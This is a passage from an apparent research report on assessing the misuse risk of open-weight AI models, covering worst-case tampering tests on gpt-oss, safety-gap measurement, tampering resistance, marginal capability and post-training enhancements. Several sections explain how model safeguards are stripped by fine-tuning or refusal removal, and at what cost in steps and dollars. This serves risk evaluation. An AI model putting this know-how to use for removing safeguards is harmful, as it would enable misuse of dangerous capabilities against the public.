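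| TroubleshootingBench | find errors in procedures that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts | below o3, clearly above the open models |

The baselines are not equally hard to beat. The 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers, which should be higher than that of a typical expert working alone, while the 54% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test described earlier, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

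Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and adding web browsing. The released model refused often only on Gryphon Free Response, so browsing probably explains much of the gain on the other tests. Adding a web browser costs little, and people often publish versions of open-weight models that don't refuse, so users with far less than a million dollars may be able to get much of the gain. Scores at several budgets would settle the question, but the study doesn't report them.

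### Little improvement at hacking

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and held back a professional-level set for the final test. The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original on that set, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on these unless it received hints. OpenAI had no human baseline but expected that a security professional could solve all five.

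The gain was small partly because the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing did not help much either. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weak general skills. The model managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these skills, and further training on hacking exercises did little to improve them.

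This explanation limits how far the result applies to later models. If general skills were the bottleneck in 2025, an open-weight model that is better at long tasks could be much better at hacking without any malicious training. The UK AI Security Institute's results for the open-weight GLM-5.2, described earlier, are consistent with this.

OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the cyber scores, including training on successful attempts by a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. It also estimated what repeated attempts could achieve, by fitting this curve to the results:

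pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. A smaller α means attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each new one adds less. If *p* is 20%, for example, reaching 75% takes 7 attempts when α is 1 and 39 when α is 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional exercises, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate. They chose a curve that always approaches 100%, which assumes the model can eventually solve every exercise. If more than a quarter of the exercises were beyond the model's ability, it would never reach 75%, however many attempts it made.

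Even if the figure is right, its significance depends on the target. An attacker searching public source code for flaws can make 367 attempts in private, and at a dollar each they would cost less than a security professional's daily pay. On a live system, if each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, the attacker has only about a 2.5% chance of getting through 366 failures unnoticed.

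### What the gpt-oss result can support

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the tests and of the earlier judgement of o3. There was little room for error in biology, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High.

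Choosing which open models to compare against is a problem in itself, and the comparison was also uneven because OpenAI retrained only its own model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this led them to underestimate the worst case for the other models. They conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

They also give three reasons why a real adversary might get more out of gpt-oss than they did:

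- The training data were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The hacking data, for instance, contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The agent software was basic. Other researchers have had better results with software that splits a task among several copies of a model, and specialised security tools or a combination of models might also help.
- Many dangerous abilities depend on knowledge more than on reasoning. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data, and an adversary who put it back might gain more than OpenAI's method did.

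All three suggest that the true worst case is higher than the measured one. Random error could make the measurement too high or too low, and some of the confidence intervals were several percentage points wide.

Researchers disagree about whether tampering tests, which change the model itself (for example, through further training), give a lower or an upper bound on worst-case behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary tests show only a lower bound, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) hold in *Deep Ignorance* that even their own tampering tests can give only a lower bound, because another attack might work better.

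A tampering test can serve as a rough ceiling for attackers who are clearly weaker than the testers, though O'Brien and colleagues are right that it can't establish a maximum over all possible attackers. OpenAI's result is probably close to a ceiling for a small criminal group in August 2025. It is much less convincing as a ceiling for a state agency with classified data and several years to work.

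The result therefore depends on which adversary the testers assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify the adversary before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure and money fairly well but sets no time limit. Wallace and colleagues also do not report how much computing power OpenAI used, so readers cannot tell whether the test matched the assumed adversary's seven-figure budget.

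### The safety gap

A less expensive test removes the safeguards and adds no new skills. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has published software for this. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

Ideally, a tester would put realistic dangerous requests to both versions and have experts check the answers. The researchers know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Instead, they multiply two separate measurements to get what they call effective dangerous capability. The first is accuracy on WMDP, a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The second is the rate at which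 the model complies with 1,111 openly harmful requests, for which the researchers published no answers.

The toolkit covers attackers who deliberately remove a model's refusals and people who accidentally remove them while training the model further for a harmless purpose. The accidental case matters because a company could weaken a model's refusals without noticing and then offer the model to the public.

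Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% for the shipped models and as high as 95% after the safeguards were removed. If we apply compliance rates of 5% and 95% to both the smallest and largest models, the gap is about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest.

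The product for the shipped models stayed roughly flat as size increased, except for a 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often than the rest. A developer who tested only shipped models could therefore conclude that larger ones were no more dangerous, even though knowledge increased considerably with size. The researchers saw the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two families are not enough to show that it holds in general.

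The absolute numbers need careful interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so the smallest model's 55% is only a little better than a rule that requires no knowledge of biology. As with hosted models, multiplying accuracy by compliance understates what a user can get from the shipped version by asking again. This hardly matters for a version that complies 95% of the time, because the product is close to the accuracy alone. The toolkit could still overestimate danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

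The method of removal also affects the result. One of the toolkit's methods typically lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while another left it almost unchanged. The multiple-choice scores did not clearly show this damage. An evaluator who uses a damaging method will underestimate what an attacker could get with a less damaging one, so a report should include a check on general quality. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, adds that the datasets are deliberately small and may not reveal everything a model can do.

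The safety gap measures how much of a model's capability its safeguards suppressed, so a small gap is not reassuring by itself. On OpenAI's cyber tests, gpt-oss had essentially no gap because it never refused. A model would also have a small gap if it lacked dangerous knowledge or if its safeguards withstood every attempt to remove them. The score after removal is more useful for estimating the capability that an open-weight release makes accessible.

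Even that score leaves out the second half of OpenAI's procedure, which trains the model for new capability. The score fits an attacker who wants a compliant model and has little money or data. Hardware can also limit the test. The toolkit could not remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors, so the researchers had to write separate software for it. Some attackers will face the same obstacle with the largest models, but they can wait for someone else to do the work.

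### Resistance to tampering as a cost

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Defences can therefore only increase the resources that tampering requires, which raises *c* in the notation above.

Researchers often count the training steps needed to undo a defence. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its parameters change slightly. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. A defence that withstands one set of training choices can fail against another. The measured number of steps is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because someone may find a method that takes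 fewer.

Developers add most of these defences after the main training, when the model has already learned the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning it at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The stricter of two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. Filtering needed less than 1% as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

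They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on relevant scientific papers. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best defences added after the original training withstood. Further training on harmless material did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the other defences they tested.

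OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It roughly halved the text in several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, then compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model that performs about as well on general benchmarks and had not had its biology data reduced. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The two findings are compatible, because a model trained on half as many documents about a subject can still learn most of what they have in common. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of filtering matter a great deal, and that developers often publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

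However carefully developers filter the training documents, a model can still use hazardous information that a user gives it, for example in a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous topics, made this harder, but none of their models withstood further training combined with supplied information. They point out that the model may help only modestly in such cases, since a person who can find the right paper could also read it. That argument is fair for single facts but less convincing for a project in which the hard part is combining many papers, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody appears to have tested this with large models.

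### Thousands of steps for tens of dollars

The attack on the filtered models took ten thousand steps, but running them required only about 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This is not an independent criticism, because Casper and O'Brien co-wrote both papers and had already conceded in the earlier one that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

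If training costs rise in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about $10,000. This might discourage a hobbyist, but it is about 1% of a $1 million budget. The cost of computing alone is therefore unlikely to stop the kind of adversary OpenAI assumed.

The best reply is that data could cost more than computing. The attack used an existing collection of about 24,000 documents. The WMDP paper reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert time. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

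This is plausible but not yet well supported. Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry results, described earlier, suggest that an attacker can get some useful training data from a hosted model despite its safeguards. They did not test models whose original training data had been filtered, so the attacker might save less with those models. Until someone measures that saving, an evaluator should report the money, data and expert hours needed to overcome a model's resistance, as well as the number of training steps, and should state which data the attacker already had.

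Once someone has removed an open-weight model's safeguards and published the result, others don't have to repeat the work. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and stress that these groups interact. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A beginner who wants a model without refusals therefore often only has to wait for someone else to publish one.

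Specially trained versions may spread less than versions that only have their refusals removed. A hobbyist gains attention by publishing a model that never refuses, but a state agency that has trained a model on secret weapons data has strong reasons to keep it private. Evaluators can reasonably estimate the capability accessible to beginners from a version without refusals, and the capability accessible to well-resourced groups from a version that has also had further training. If a specially trained version leaked, the estimate for beginners would need revising, because a developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

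### Which developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, one from each developer. The documentation for six of them at least mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only gpt-oss came with published results of tampering tests, and the researchers knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. They caution that developers may have run tests without mentioning them.

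Their survey stopped in October 2025, so it does not cover the open-weight releases of 2026. The practice has since gained the support of at least one developer. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. The framework calls for developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from a model through further training, and describes such worst-case tests as necessary before an open-weight release. It would allow full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and likely modified versions.

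The framework uses Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own servers, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The account of the release does not specify whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning. If they did, publishing the assumed adversary, budget and scores would let outsiders compare GLM-5.3 with gpt-oss. Missing data and basic software limited gpt-oss, and a second developer might also be able to reduce those limits.

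## Subtracting what users could already obtain

A worst-case score shows how much an attacker could get from a release, but some of that may have been within reach already. Marginal capability leaves that part out. If B(*u*, *b*, *t*) is the best expected score that the user can reach on the same tasks without the release, then

M(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*) = A(*r*, *u*, *b*, *t*) − B(*u*, *b*, *t*).

Someone who has the release can always ignore it and use something else. If we count that option in A, M can't fall below zero.

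*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, is the closest thing to an official statement of this approach. It covers only "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces" and recommends that developers assess a new model against the tools attackers already have, including existing models. The subtraction is the same, but the guidelines apply it to risk rather than capability, so they also consider how likely and how severe the harm is.

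The guidelines are still a draft, as far as public records show. NIST's notice for this second version, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, stresses the marginal approach and sets a comment deadline of 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists nothing after that deadline.

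### The same user and the same budget

Both terms in the subtraction have to refer to the same user with the same budget. In this invented example, the scores are success rates on a set of hazardous tasks:

| Budget | Older model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| $5,000 | 40% | 48% | 8 points |

An evaluator who spent $5,000 on the new model and $1,000 on the older one would report a gain of 18 points, which is wrong for either budget.

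The table also shows that a user can now reach 40% for $1,000 instead of $5,000. A criminal group with hundreds of targets might care more about that saving than about a few extra points. NIST asks developers to consider whether a model lowers the cost of malicious activity or increases its scale or effectiveness. Evaluators could therefore report marginal capability in money as well as in points.

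The result also depends on the type of user. NIST notes that some attackers, such as those in a professional laboratory, are already likely to succeed without a model. Suppose a release raises a beginner's success rate from 5% to 25% and a state laboratory's from 85% to 88%. The beginner gains 20 percentage points and the laboratory only 3, even though the laboratory has far more accessible capability.

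### What each baseline can answer

Evaluators use several baselines, and each answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and other internet sources | How much does AI help compared with having no AI? | Credits the new model with help that older models already gave |
| Existing open-weight models | What does the release add to what people can already download and keep? | Evaluators may test these models without the improvements users have made |
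| Rival hosted models | What could users get elsewhere if the developer withheld this release? | Depends on the rivals' safeguards, which can change |
| Human experts | How close does the model come to a specialist's performance? | Most users can't call on a specialist |

The choice of baseline can change the estimate severalfold. Suppose beginners succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone, 30% with last year's models and 34% with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by 24 percentage points over the internet alone and by 4 points over what people already had. The first figure is useful for judging the total effect of AI, but only the second measures the effect of this release.

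The baseline should include what other people have built from existing open-weight models. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool apparently based on the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. They used it to estimate how much a browsing tool or further training could improve an open model.

Rival hosted models are harder to use as a baseline because their safeguards limit what users can get. In the gpt-oss comparison, Wallace and colleagues treated helpful-only o3's score as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by defeating its safeguards. Subtracting an upper estimate of the baseline gives a lower estimate of marginal capability. If o3 would score 50% without safeguards but a particular user could get only 30% from it, a new open model that scores 45% adds 15 points for that user, even though it is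 weaker than o3.

A hosted baseline can also disappear. If the rival company tightens its filters a month later, B falls, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model still have it. A comparison with hosted models on release day is therefore weak support for releasing a model's weights.

An expert's score belongs in a user's baseline only if the user could get that expert's help. A state weapons programme employs specialists, so its baseline includes their performance. A beginner's baseline is what a beginner can do without the model. NIST therefore suggests measuring how much a model helps novices by testing novices with and without it, as well as experts.

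For some capabilities, such as designing new biological agents, NIST says evaluators often have neither an existing baseline nor a safe laboratory test. They may have to rely on expert judgement to estimate both what users could do with the model and what they could do without it.

### What a difference in scores means

Even with the right baseline, a 5-point gain on a test may not mean an equal gain in real attacks. NIST distinguishes tests that closely represent real misuse, such as having a model find and exploit flaws in real software, from looser proxies. Closely representative tests can support conclusions about a model's absolute performance, while proxies are better suited to comparing it with another model or with people.

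Differences also shrink as scores approach 100%. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 scored less than 10 points higher than Mythos 5, but the failure rate fell from 11.6% to 2.0%, nearly a sixfold drop. That could be a substantial improvement for an attacker who gets only one chance, yet it might fall below a limit expressed in points. Harder tasks would give a better comparison.

The difference between two uncertain scores is also more uncertain than either score. If one model succeeds in 30 of 100 independent attempts and another in 35, the measured gain is 5 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 18. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take nearly 1,900 attempts with each model. A rule that allows a release if it adds less than 5 points therefore requires either much larger tests than evaluators usually run or a clear statement of how to treat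 uncertain results.

### When one model gets more effort

Developers know their own model best and have the most reason to test it thoroughly. They may run older models with basic tools and no further training. In this invented example, an older model scores 30% with light elicitation and 42% with heavy elicitation, while a new model scores 35% and 48%:

| | Older model, light elicitation | Older model, heavy elicitation |
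|---|---|---|
| **New model, light elicitation** | 5 points ahead | 7 points behind |
| **New model, heavy elicitation** | 18 points ahead | 6 points ahead |

The new model is 5 or 6 points ahead when the evaluator puts equal effort into both models. Its marginal contribution looks three times as large if the evaluator gets the best possible performance from only the new model, and it appears to add nothing if the evaluator does so for only the older one.

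OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, so the retrained model's small lead over them in biology probably overstates what the release added. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss as released, without browsing, with those models, at least one rival scored about as well on most of the tests.

Putting extra effort into eliciting the new model is the safer mistake, since it makes the release look more dangerous than it is. If an older model still scores higher, the developer has good evidence that the new model adds little on that test. Extra effort on the older models is more worrying, because a developer could use it to make a release appear to change nothing. Reports should give the money and staff time spent on eliciting each model.

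Testing both models with equal effort can also mislead if the budget is small. The UK AI Security Institute's results, described earlier, suggest that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do. If so, a comparison at a small budget would understate what the new model adds for a well-funded attacker. NIST asks evaluators to account for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the effect of that gap only if both models would improve by the same amount with the attacker's resources.

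### Small steps that add up

Suppose regulators allow any release that adds less than 5 percentage points to the best score available. The best score is 30% at the start, and five developers in turn release models that score 34%, 38%, 42%, 46% and 50%. Each model adds 4 points and passes. Together they add 20 points, although a single release that added 20 would have failed. A developer could also exploit the rule by releasing one large improvement in several stages.

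The general ability of open-weight models has also risen through a series of smaller steps. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A version of DeepSeek R1 released in May 2025 scores 142.2 on it. Later open-weight models include Qwen3-235B (145.8, July 2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5, December), Kimi K2.5 (148.2, January 2026) and Kimi K2.6 (151.6, April). The largest step in this series is 3.6 points, but the total rise is 9.4, which is more than the 8.2 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

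The index doesn't measure hazardous capability, so these figures show only how progress can accumulate. The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models in the series also overlap, so an evaluator could have judged every step to be within the margin of error.

Supporters of marginal comparisons can reply that withholding one release changes little when equivalents exist. If another open model already scores 46%, the fourth developer in the example would deprive legitimate users of a useful product by withholding its model, without hindering attackers. If the best alternative scores 42%, withholding the model limits attackers to one that scores 4 points lower, but only until someone else publishes a model as good as the withheld one.

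The reply is convincing for a single release but fails as a general rule. The equivalents exist because earlier developers released them, perhaps using the same argument. If all five developers follow it, capability rises by 20 points without anyone deciding whether 50% is acceptable.

Wallace and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without a clear jump at any one release. In the example, an absolute limit of 45% would stop the fourth release even though it adds only 4 points.

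OpenAI nevertheless gave marginal comparisons more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights. That seems at least as good a reason for an absolute limit, since none of the five developers can take their model back if the total turns out to be too high after the fifth release.

The two measures are most useful together because they inform different decisions. Marginal capability helps a developer predict what withholding a model would achieve. Absolute capability shows whether attackers can already do too much, whichever model they use. If absolute capability is high but the marginal gain is close to zero, blocking one release will do little, and governments may get more from rules that apply to all developers or from better defences against attacks. If both are high, the case for withholding the model is much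 stronger.

Some absolute thresholds contain an implicit comparison. OpenAI's High level for biology requires a model to give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", which means more help than they would otherwise have had. If the baseline includes last year's models, the threshold rises every year, and a series of small improvements might never cross it. A threshold of this kind therefore needs a fixed baseline date. If the baseline is what novices could do before capable language models existed, for example, the improvements add up and eventually cross the threshold.

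### How far open models trail

The baseline rises as other developers catch up. For hosted models, a useful measure of this is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January.

Epoch calculated this from its index for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took that day's best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

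This is a generous test. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The choice of test matters for a model like Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out five months before Kimi K2.6. The scores are uncertain enough that Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro could be about equally capable.

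Epoch AI also measured the average capability gap on a given day and found 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). It had previously reported a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase is small compared with the effect of the choice of criterion, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models, and the index leaves out models with too few public results.

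The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the lag was 4 to 7 months, based on running open and closed models on its own tests. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older, and this fits the upper end of the range. The institute probably underestimated the open models slightly, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

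Other recent evidence is less directly relevant to hazardous work. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model scored 60. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's models commercially successful. If that also holds for hacking, the July estimate may already be out of date.

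None of these figures measures how soon an ordinary user can benefit. A skilled group could use a new open-weight model the day it is released, while a beginner may have to wait for a hosted version, so the baseline rises at different times for different users.

### Marginal capability can shrink while absolute capability grows

A release can become more useful to attackers while its marginal capability falls. In this invented example, users learn to get more from a model after its release, which the next section discusses, but the alternatives improve faster:

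| Months after release | Best score with the release | Best score without it | Marginal capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 4 | 54% | 50% | 4 points |
| 8 | 57% | 56% | 1 point |

After eight months, a user gets 7 points more from the release than on the first day, but the release adds only 1 point to what they could get elsewhere. Someone who tracked only marginal capability might conclude that the danger had nearly passed, even though attackers could do more than before.

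The last column also assumes that the alternatives would have improved just as much without the release. That may be false, because other developers can train their models on a hosted model's answers or build new versions from published weights. If 6 of the 16 points gained by the alternatives came from using the release in these ways, the best score without it would have been 50% after eight months, and the release's marginal capability would be 7 points instead of 1.

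Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, but an evaluator can bound the marginal capability. After eight months, it is 17 points if the evaluator keeps the baseline at its release-day value of 40%, thereby attributing all later progress elsewhere to the release. It falls to 1 point if the evaluator uses the current baseline of 56%, which means attributing none of that progress to the release. The true value lies between the two as long as the release did not slow other developers down.

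## How much more can be drawn out after release

People can learn to get more out of a model for years while its parameters stay the same. A post-training enhancement is a technique that raises a model's performance after its main training. It can be as small as a better prompt or as large as months of further training. Such techniques explain why accessible capability can rise with the date *t*, as described earlier.

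### Why an unchanged model yields more later

Better prompts and agent software usually bring the easiest gains. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares two versions of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a small difference in their prompts. The prompt change improved performance beyond the test environment that had inspired it, but the agent used more tokens. It is still unclear whether the change helped the model use its information better or just made it work longer.

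New tools can have a larger effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. The extra training took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Toolformer then outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train.

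Further training can also improve a model without any outside data. Haluptzok and co-authors (2022) had language models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions to see which were correct, and trained the models on those. This took about 0.04% as much computing as the original training. Afterward, the smallest model scored higher than a model that had been trained with 22 times as much computing but had not received the extra training. The scores counted a puzzle as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded.

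Training an older model on a newer model's answers can improve it. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train. This method requires a stronger model, so it cannot improve the best model of its day, but most releases are surpassed within months and can then be improved this way. The chemistry results of Kaunismaa and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the method can work even when the stronger model has safeguards.

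Cheaper computing lets users run a known method on a larger scale. AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, generates many candidate programs and submits a few of them. A 300-million-parameter version that generated a million candidates per problem outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version that generated a thousand, although the larger version took about 100 times as much computing to train. A million candidates may be too expensive for most users on release day, but each time the price of computing halves, they can afford twice as many.

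Users of a hosted model can usually change only the prompts, tools and agent software around it, unless the developer lets them train it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a trivia test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the amount of extra training computing that would have produced it. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and find it in four steps:

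1. Train a model with an amount of computing *C* and measure its score.
2. Apply the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate *C′*, the computing needed to train a model that reaches the new score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose a model scores 40% and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points. A new prompting method raises the score to 54%. Reaching 54% through training alone would take 10^(14/20), or about five, times as much compute, so the method has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5.

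Davidson and colleagues use the same calculation for a real technique from Lightman and co-authors (2023), who trained a model to check mathematical solutions. Scores rose by 8 points when people marked each step of the training solutions rather than only the final answer. A model trained with about 200 times as much computing scored 20 points higher. The technique's gain is therefore about 200^(8/20), or roughly 8.

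Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The table gives five of the examples:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
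| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times higher |
| Training the model to use a web browser | over 13 on factual questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Agent software that searches through possible next steps | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times higher |

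Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so many more people can afford to improve such a model than to train one. These figures leave out labour. The step-by-step checking described above needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

The survey used published results and included no new experiments. Many of its figures are lower bounds because researchers had tested only a few model sizes. Researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which their technique does well. In some comparisons, the larger model had too little training for its size, which made the enhancement look better than it was.

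A very large gain may also mean only that extra training does little to improve scores on that benchmark. The measure can be unstable. Minerva, a model trained further on scientific papers, had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark and 6 on another when it also chose its most common answer from many attempts. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

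The combined effect of several enhancements is mostly unknown. Multiplying their separate gains would probably overestimate it, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one after another, to a version with about a billion parameters, which raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the additions slightly lowered the score. Together, the six techniques improved performance about as much as using six times the training compute would have, which is only slightly more than many single techniques achieve in the survey.

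These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built many of the techniques into their products. A model that already reasons step by step and uses a browser at release cannot gain again from having those techniques added.

### What reasoning models added

The survey came out before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to them. It plots scores against training computing for OpenAI's GPT models to estimate how much computing GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate is about nine times as much as it used. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to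 the computing used.

For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally. Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and it calls the estimates highly uncertain.

About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This again suggests that such gains would help more with exploits than with laboratory advice.

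Careful testing can miss some gains, such as those from reasoning training. An evaluator who had tried every public technique on GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 would not have found these gains. Anyone with enough computing power can apply such a method to an open-weight model released before the method existed.

### METR's measurement on agent tasks

In 2024, METR measured post-training gains directly to help evaluators decide how large a safety margin to leave. It collected 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 groups, such as solving programming puzzles, repairing a server and answering difficult questions with a web browser. The models worked as agents and could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

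METR first tested successive versions of GPT-4 with a simple agent program. The version with no post-training completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. This 25-point increase was about as large as the difference between METR's best agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and on GPT-4.

METR then tried to improve on the June version. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, with a margin of error of about 6 points on each figure, so the increase was not statistically significant.

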